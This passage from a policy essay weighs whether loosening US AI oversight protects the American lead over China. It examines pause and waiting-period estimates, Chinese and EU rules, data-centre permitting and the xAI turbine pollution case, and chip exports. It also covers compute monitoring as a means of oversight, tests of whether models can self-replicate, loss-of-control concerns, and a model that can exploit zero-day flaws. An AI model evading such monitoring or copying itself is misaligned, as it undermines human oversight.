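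A wait before release can be much longer. Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment, according to Abiri. An American rule that delayed every model by that long would use up most of the lead Sacks estimates. But most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their documents. Chinese companies also narrowed the gap while these rules applied. They might have narrowed it faster without the rules, but a company can keep working on its next model while it waits for permission to release the current one.

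Anthropic's recent delay gives some idea of how far stopping part of the research would set American companies back. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

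In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a six-week pause at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company presumably starts its training run later but with better methods. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate.

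Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A six-week delay may decide which American company releases the best model in the spring and still make little difference to when anyone reaches a dangerous capability. One company's pause is also weak evidence of how oversight would affect the national lead, because OpenAI and Google kept training, whereas a law would bind all three companies.

A rule's effect seems to depend more on what it interrupts than on how long it lasts. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects that if companies did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The shorter wait delays progress more than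 the six-week pause because it recurs with every new model and keeps researchers from using their best one.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. His estimate generously assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm his.

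These forecasts are very uncertain, and nobody has yet been able to check them against events. The AI Futures Project also argues that such measures do too little, which gives it some reason to find small delays. If its model badly underestimates the delays, the regulatory-drag premise is stronger than it appears here.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. It would then limit the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Disclosure would slow the United States very little, but the cap would set it back by more than its entire lead over China, unless China slowed down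 too.

### Evidence from other industries

Abiri also argues that well-designed regulation can speed up innovation. The evidence comes mainly from other industries, and most of it supports a narrower claim.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which new financial firms test products under its supervision. Abiri reports that the sandbox cut the time firms needed to get authorisation by 40 percent, and that participants' funding rose by 15 percent. The first figure compares the sandbox with the authority's ordinary approval process, so it shows only that one form of regulation can be quicker than another. American developers need no approval to release a model, so a sandbox would have no waiting time to cut unless Congress introduced licensing.

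The same problem affects Abiri's example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, which is good evidence that fixed deadlines and properly funded reviewers save time. But 9.9 months is still longer than Sacks's highest estimate of the lead over China, so a drug-style review of every frontier model would cause a very serious delay.

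Abiri cites an analysis of 58 studies as showing that environmental rules consistently encourage innovation. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), whom Abiri also cites, conclude more modestly that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. This is roughly what one would expect, since a limit on exhaust fumes creates a market for electric cars. A duty to test AI models would probably encourage better testing in the same way, but it is much less likely to make the models themselves more capable.

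Some of the best evidence that rules reduce innovation concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

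The GDPR result is a large effect, but many app developers are tiny, and a legal bill that Google could easily pay can put a two-person company out of business. Small American banks complained of a similar burden under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis. Frontier developers are few and well funded, so the GDPR result is a better guide to what might happen if an AI law applied to every start-up that builds a product on someone else's model.

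Even for Europe as a whole, regulation may not be the main cause of the technology gap. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, attributes the gap far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, while accepting that digital rules impose costs on smaller firms.

### Back to the break-even test

The table applies the break-even test to the delays estimated above, using each delay as m, the months of lead gained by dropping a rule. It keeps the earlier example's invented values of one unit for a month of lead (v) and 100 units for the harm. Dropping a rule is not worthwhile if it raises the chance of harm by more than the figure in the last column.

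| Rule | Time gained by dropping it (m) | Break-even increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports to the government | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days (Lifland) | About 0.1 percentage points |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | 2–4 weeks (Lifland) | 0.5–1 percentage points |
| 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for research | 2–5 months (Lifland) | 2–5 percentage points |
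| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research | About 12 months (Larsen and Dean) | About 12 percentage points |

The middle column assumes that China does not slow down when the United States does. If Chinese companies depend on American models as much as Lifland and colleagues believe, the true values of m are lower. For a safety test that delays a release but not research, m is harder to estimate. It is perhaps a few days if security depends on what American laboratories can do, and the full length of the test if security depends on what the army or a power company can use.

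There is much less evidence about v, the value of an extra month of lead. At present, an extra month means that only US companies have some new ability for one month longer. That is worth almost nothing to national security if the ability is a better writing assistant, but it could be worth a good deal if the ability is finding flaws in software, provided that people repair the flaws before anyone can download a similar model. If AI is about to accelerate its own development, v could be many times higher.

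A higher v would barely affect the case for reporting rules, because their m is close to zero. It would matter a great deal for the 60- to 90-day wait, since at five units a month the break-even increase in risk would be 10 to 25 percentage points. Treating v as constant probably understates the harm from the compute cap, because a year's delay could put China ahead, and falling behind may be much worse than having a shorter lead.

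## Do China, the European Union and Britain regulate AI less?

China and the European Union both have stricter binding AI rules than the United States federal government has ever had. By January 2025, when David Sacks complained that Biden had restricted American companies without asking whether China would do the same, Chinese companies already had to pass a government security assessment before opening a chatbot to the public. Of the three, only Britain has left frontier developers about as free as the US federal government has.

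### What a Chinese company must do before a launch

China's main AI rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt, so the measures restrict products but mostly do not restrict research.

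A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must train it on data that comes from lawful sources and respects copyright, and it needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information. The chatbot's output must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity. The same article of the regulations also prohibits discrimination and violations of privacy.

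In China, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In guidance on these assessments from February 2024, TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, asked companies to write at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers were acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions on forbidden subjects. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set of questions it should answer, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

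After the launch, the company must label generated images and video, remove and report illegal content, and adjust the model. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service for serious violations and, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), may take down public services that never completed the filing.

China's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the draft required training data to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires only effective measures to improve quality. The draft also required every provider to pass an assessment and did not exempt research. Baidu and Xiaomi were among the companies that commented on it. The law firm Slaughter and May likewise saw a move away from prescriptive technical requirements. Chinese officials were therefore already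 giving up some control in 2023 to speed up development, but they kept the political limits on content.

Baidu's six-month wait to release ERNIE Bot, which Abiri attributes to the security assessment, was partly due to the rules being new. Baidu unveiled the chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect. The government was still writing the rules for most of the wait, so it is weak evidence of how long a review takes once the rules are settled.

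### Political control and safety testing

A Chinese chatbot could pass its assessment by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still help someone make a pathogen. DeepSeek, a company subject to these rules, made R1, which answered most of the questions about biological weapons that Anthropic's testers asked.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviewed China's AI rules up to the end of 2025 and found that they mainly addressed harmful content and ordinary security problems. A national standard of April 2025, for example, lists 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well, and want each frontier developer to commit in advance to specific safeguards it will apply if a model becomes dangerously capable.

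Some Chinese companies test for these dangers voluntarily. Seventeen, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. A government-affiliated institute examined 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two high-risk.

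China's binding rules required little more than America's did on the dangers that most concern American security officials. The rules do burden companies, but much of that burden serves to protect the Communist Party from criticism. An American legislator could reasonably propose a check before release without adopting China's criteria.

### What China has added since

In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and its computer emergency response team revised their AI Safety Governance Framework, which now includes preventing a loss of human control over AI as a governing principle. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. In October, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to add provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

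In April 2026, ten Chinese government bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. Unlike the 2023 measures, this requirement applies to research, so it could slow Chinese developers more than the chatbot assessments do. The effect will depend largely on how strict the committees are, and a company's own committee may be lenient.

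China's rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction, took effect on 15 July. Regulators had proposed that a human must take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user talks about suicide, but replaced this with a looser duty to intervene. Regulators also banned virtual romantic partners for minors. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during the year, largely because of rules on labelling AI-generated content.

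Chinese officials are also paying more attention to catastrophic risks. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, China's AI regulator highlighted loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats in September 2026, and TC260 released a third version of its framework that month. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described plans for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system but gave no date for them.

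China still has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted one, but two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Enforcing tests for catastrophic risks would also take expertise that the government may not have. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that, in both China and the United States, the agencies with authority over AI lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models.

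### What the European Union delayed

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The most extensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the law's requirements before selling it.

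In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus, postponed many of those duties days before they were due to begin. It also added two bans, one of which is in the last row of the table below.

| Rule | Original date | Date as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
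| Marking of AI-generated content by generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Because of the delay, a company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling that version for years without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

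The omnibus also weakened some duties permanently. Companies now only have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. The omnibus removed industrial machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, must add corresponding safety requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

European lawmakers justified the changes on practical and economic grounds, and did not argue that Europe needed looser rules for its national security. Technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister speaking for the member governments, called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union".

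The Commission had already given up on another proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over harm from AI by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People harmed by AI can still use a revised EU law on defective products, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

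### What still binds frontier developers in Europe

The omnibus kept the main duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025 and are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

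Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, but those that do not sign must show it another way. According to Zhang and colleagues, signatories must write a safety framework before putting a model on the market. It must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to report it.

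The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Enforcement of other parts of the act is weaker because it depends on member states setting up their own authorities (Data Protection Report, 2026).

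American companies that sell their models in Europe must meet these duties regardless of which rules Washington repeals. Chinese companies must meet them too, so looser rules at home give neither country's developers an advantage in the European market.

### Britain's new name and missing bill

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing frontier models but still relied on developers' cooperation because it had no legal power to demand access.

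The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Kyle later planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies in Britain were fighting over bitterly. By the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill, and no British statute required frontier developers to test their models.

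### Did American deregulation spread?

Abiri's prediction of "mutually assured deregulation" depends on looser rules spreading from one country to another. Washington could press other governments to loosen their rules, or those governments could do so on their own for fear of losing business to American companies.

The Trump administration certainly put pressure on other governments. Abiri describes Trump as threatening to leave international AI agreements and pushing allies to deregulate. Britain is the clearest case of a government that may have responded. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance spoke, and renamed its AI Safety Institute three days later. But Britain was not copying an American decision, because Washington did not rename its own institute until June, and the British institute kept all its powers.

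The European delays have causes that predate Trump's return to office. The Council of the EU traces them to October 2024, when European leaders responded to two reports on the continent's weak competitiveness. On 8 November, three days after Trump won the election, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution". American pressure may have influenced the AI proposal that followed in November 2025, but the wish to cut regulation came first. That wish came partly from fear of falling behind the American economy, which probably mattered more in Europe than direct pressure did.

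The timing of the liability directive's withdrawal is more suspicious, because the Commission announced it on the day of Vance's speech. But the proposal had been stuck for more than two years, and the Commission must have started writing its plan before that day. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Financial Times that week that the EU was cutting regulation to become more competitive and was not giving in to Washington.

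Other changes increased regulation. The EU banned AI-generated sexual images after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. South Korea, an American ally, brought a general AI law into force in January 2026. China tightened its rules through both years.

China's leaders also talk about AI more cautiously than Trump does. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new limits, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). The United States opposes international oversight through the United Nations and China does not, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). China gives up very little by supporting oversight that does not yet exist, so its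 domestic rules are better evidence of its intentions.

These events do not fit a strong version of Abiri's prediction, in which countries take turns repealing their safeguards. They might fit a weaker version, in which competition discourages governments from passing new laws. That would help explain Britain's missing bill and perhaps China's reluctance to adopt a general AI law. The weaker version is much harder to test, because nobody can observe the laws that governments would otherwise have passed.

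So far, China has not cancelled out American gains by loosening its own rules, which is one point in favour of looser American rules. But the progress of Chinese companies undermines Sacks's complaint that Biden's rules put American companies at a disadvantage. DeepSeek and Moonshot had to satisfy Chinese regulators before offering chatbots to the public at home, a heavier burden than the reports Biden wanted, and they still stayed within months of the leading American models.

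## How was investment in computing power tied to national security?

Permits for data centres and power plants affect the American lead over China more directly than reporting rules do, because the permits determine how much computing power companies can bring into operation. Developers have generally made models more capable by using more computing power to train them. Computing power also limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model can work at once.

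Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest data centre operating in the United States, gives an idea of the scale. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it had roughly 770,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. They needed nearly a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, roughly the speed of Nvidia's best chip in 2022, the site could in theory reach Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in a day and a half.

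Electricity is as much a limit on AI as chips are. American data centres used about 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A large data centre can wait years for a connection to the grid.

Biden had already treated this shortage as a security problem. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, he told the Defense and Energy departments in Executive Order 14141 to lease land to companies building AI data centres. In return, the companies had to bring new clean power and evaluate the national-security implications of models they developed there. Trump revoked the order in July and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which still offers federal land but drops both conditions. The new order lists data centres among the technologies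 "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership".

### Who pays

Most of the investment in computing power is private. On 21 January 2025 Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. OpenAI said the project would create jobs and help protect the national security of the United States and its allies. Trump offered no federal money, but said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. By September 2025, part of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running, but most of Stargate had not been built. OpenAI said the sites planned by then would need nearly 7 gigawatts of power and cost more than $400 billion over three years.

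Public spending has been far smaller. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department would combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The order provided no money, and the department announced about $320 million for the work that December, less than a thousandth of Stargate's advertised budget. The Genesis Mission did not shorten any safety or environmental check.

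The government has helped mainly through legal favours, which cost the Treasury little and can save a company months. The first came on 20 January 2025, when Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use emergency procedures for energy projects, including under the laws that protect wetlands and endangered species. The Interior Department then set a target of about 28 days for full environmental reviews that normally take a year or more. The Energy Department used a separate emergency power to keep ageing power plants open, beginning with a coal plant in Michigan in May 2025. Trump left wind and solar power out of the emergency, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country urgently needed more electricity.

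### Which checks the government shortened

Order 14318 covers any AI data centre that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, about a tenth of what Colossus 2's chips use. A project can also qualify if its sponsor commits $500 million, if it "protects national security", or if any of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Because size alone is enough, a large data centre that generates advertising videos would qualify even if it had no national security use.

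The order mainly targets the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Trump told agencies to find or create categories of data-centre work that could skip detailed review. He also told them to presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review. If a company built a $2 billion data centre with a $900 million federal loan, the loan would not normally trigger a review, although building on federal land still might.

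Under other provisions, wildlife agencies are to shorten their checks by assessing the next ten years of common construction work together, instead of project by project. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is to speed up permits by changing its rules on air, water and toxic waste. The Defense Department may lease land on military bases. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where scientists enriched uranium during the Second World War.

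Some of the administration's proposals have a direct military purpose. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025) reports that the plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence agencies, and for agreements giving the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a war or national emergency. These proposals depend much less on assumptions about a race with China than a general exemption for large data centres does.

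Officials also tried to shorten the wait for grid connections. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write rules for connecting very large users, with faster studies for those willing to cut their consumption when power is short. Many developers plan to generate their own electricity instead. Qiang and colleagues report that 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity was in development to power American data centres directly in mid-2026, nearly double the figure six months earlier. Developers will not build all of it. Nearly half of the proposed equipment would pollute more per unit of electricity than a modern gas plant.

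The EPA loosened the rules for these generators in January 2026. Reilly (2026), in *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push*, reported that the agency had dramatically weakened limits on smog-forming pollution from new gas plants. The agency also created a category for "temporary" turbines, which can stay in one place for up to 24 months. If a turbine stays longer, the ordinary requirements apply to its whole stay (EPA, 2026). In May the agency proposed redefining when construction begins, which determines how much a developer may build before getting an air permit.

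### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024. It installed 35 gas turbines there without permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). County officials maintained that the turbines did not need permits, although EPA policy had long been that they did, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines, which had to use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a system that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, according to the Tri-State Defender.

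Evidence about pollution from the first site is mixed. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. They found that average nitrogen dioxide in the area had risen by 3 percent, but peak levels right around the data centre had risen by 79 percent. In AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, University of Memphis researchers estimated that fine particles, a different pollutant, would increase by only about 1 percent. Fine particle levels were already above the national limit.

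For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it would not need permits, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The regulator considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 69 by August 2026, only 14 of which had selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The state had approved 41 permanent turbines in March, all with SCR, but construction delays kept the temporary ones running.

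Two groups of scientists measured the effect with TEMPO, a satellite instrument that maps air pollution over North America every daylight hour. Qiang and colleagues compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with air 10 to 20 kilometres away, on the same days in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. In data from a second satellite, this was the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The pollution also grew as xAI added turbines and spread downwind, which makes another cause unlikely.

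Scientists disagree about how much the turbines emit. Gauld and colleagues estimated an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, about 19 times the annual limit in the permanent plant's permit. Qiang and colleagues used the turbines' models and running times to calculate 216 kilograms an hour for April to July, about five times that limit. Gas deliveries to the site in late summer imply 181 to 309 kilograms an hour, which supports the lower estimate. By either estimate, the state's exemption allowed several times more pollution than its permit for the same site.

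About 116,000 people live in the area where pollution rose most. Three quarters of them are Black, and two thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators had no say in Mississippi's decision. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect health. More than 80 percent of the deaths would occur outside Mississippi. The estimate omits ozone, childhood asthma and the particles the turbines emit directly, so the full harm is probably greater.

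The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. It asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits, order pollution controls and impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. The department wrote that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", in a filing quoted by the Mississippi Free Press (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the court that the military had used a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in recent attacks on Iran. He added that hindering the company's work on Grok would make it harder for the military to keep pace with adversaries, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

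xAI gave its own defence in an October brief, described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company said Grok would "effectively cease to function" if the court stopped the turbines, and that the site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It pointed out that the state had approved the turbines in writing, that the area officially meets federal air standards, and that it had already removed nearly a dozen of them. The point about air standards is weaker than it sounds, because the two nearest recently active nitrogen dioxide monitors are at least 25 kilometres away, outside the polluted area.

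The military's reliance on Grok is a serious reason not to cut off the power suddenly, but it does not explain why most of the turbines lacked selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Qiang and colleagues calculate that, over 30 years, fitting SCR to a new turbine prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost, but that over a single temporary stay it costs more than the damage it prevents. Classifying turbines as temporary therefore makes SCR seem not worth the cost, even though a company can move the same turbine from site to site for decades.

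So far the courts have not accepted national security as a reason to end the case. On 19 October the district court ruled that the government could take part in the lawsuit but had no right to dismiss it, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. Four days later the government asked the court to declare that the lawsuit could not continue over the government's objection. On 30 October, when xAI had been running turbines in Southaven for more than a year, Judge Debra Brown rejected the company's request to dismiss the case, finding that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

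Southaven residents have also sued over the noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supports the project. In a letter to the court about the NAACP's lawsuit, he wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity bills from rising. Communities across the country have opposed data centres over their electricity use and its effect on bills. Trump said in September 2026 that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities", according to The Straits Times. He also said a community's only reason to oppose a data centre was wanting to "end up being backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

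### Selling chips to China

The administration's case for building quickly at home is based on the assumption that computing power determines who leads in AI, but its export policy has sometimes given China access to more of it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew Biden's "diffusion rule", two days before companies had to comply with its limits on chip sales to most of the world. The department said the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. The older controls on chip sales to China remained.

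Trump then loosened export controls on chips too. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again in July, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The payments raise money for the Treasury but do not make the chips less useful to Chinese AI developers.

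Officials reply that a complete ban would help China in the long run. Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and their money would help Huawei catch up. If they buy from Nvidia, they keep depending on American technology. The H200 was also already a generation behind Nvidia's best chip. Trump made a similar argument about the rest of the world in Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, which promotes exports of American AI so that fewer countries rely on "technologies developed by our adversaries".

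This reply is strongest if Huawei can soon make enough good chips to meet Chinese demand. If it cannot, each American chip sold to China adds computing power the country would otherwise lack. It is also hard to argue that a few weeks of safety testing would endanger the American lead but large sales of advanced chips would not.

Smuggling weakens the remaining export controls. The AI Action Plan recommended exploring technology to verify where chips are and monitoring more closely the countries where chips are likely to be diverted. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that its Operation Gatekeeper investigation had shut down a China-linked smuggling network whose members had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

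### Counting computers as a form of oversight

Compute is unusually easy to monitor because hundreds of thousands of chips using a gigawatt of electricity are hard to hide, whereas a thief can carry a model's weights on a hard drive. A regulator who knows where the large clusters are also knows which few companies could be training a frontier model. The reporting duties in Biden's order would have given the government this information, but Trump revoked the order.

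Outsiders can still learn a good deal about where the clusters are. State records list the number of turbines at Southaven, and the news outlet Floodlight used a thermal camera on a drone to film some of them running. Gauld and colleagues showed that a satellite can track a site's growth through its pollution, but they could not have detected the plant if its turbines had met the permanent permit's limits. The method therefore works best on the dirtiest sites and would miss a data centre that takes clean power from the grid.

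The greater loss is information that outsiders cannot see, such as a company's plans for its next training run. A plume of nitrogen dioxide shows that a power plant is running, but not whether the computers it powers are answering customers' questions or training a more dangerous model. The loss is limited, though, because the permanent reporting rule was still only a proposal.

Even a complete list of clusters would not show what they are used for. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or using one. Research that makes models safer is harder to distinguish from research that makes them more capable, partly because some research does both.

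### What the extra compute does to risk

A developer can use a new data centre to serve customers, build more capable models or make existing ones safer. According to Gan, at least 73 percent of the compute spending in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan's model of compute shares suggests that moving some compute to safety research could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. Order 14318 does not require companies to reserve any compute for safety. Without such a requirement, companies racing each other will probably use most of the extra compute to build more capable models and serve customers.

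More public money could go to safety. The AI Action Plan proposed giving academics and start-ups easier access to computing, which could help researchers outside the large companies study how models fail. It also recommended a military research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems, but both proposals are small compared with a project like Stargate.

The break-even test gives a different result for power plants than for AI rules. A company that waits a year for electricity loses a year of using that compute, so dropping a permit rule can save much more time (m) than dropping a reporting duty. The direct harm from the Southaven turbines is also limited, at an estimated four to nine deaths a year, and SCR would prevent most of it without giving up the power. The effect on AI risk is harder to limit, because faster building brings dangerous capabilities sooner. If the government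 speeds up construction while asking companies for less information about their models, it will have less time to prepare for those capabilities and less warning of them.

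## Why did some federal review return in 2026?

By the spring of 2026, American AI models had become good enough at hacking to threaten American banks, hospitals and government computers. This gave officials who had resisted oversight on national-security grounds a security reason to examine new models before release. It also weakened the premise that deregulation made the country safer on balance, because these models could do damage at home long before a Chinese company matched them.

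### Mythos and the talk of licensing

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the company said Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones a program's makers do not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, and OpenAI soon did the same with a similar one, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

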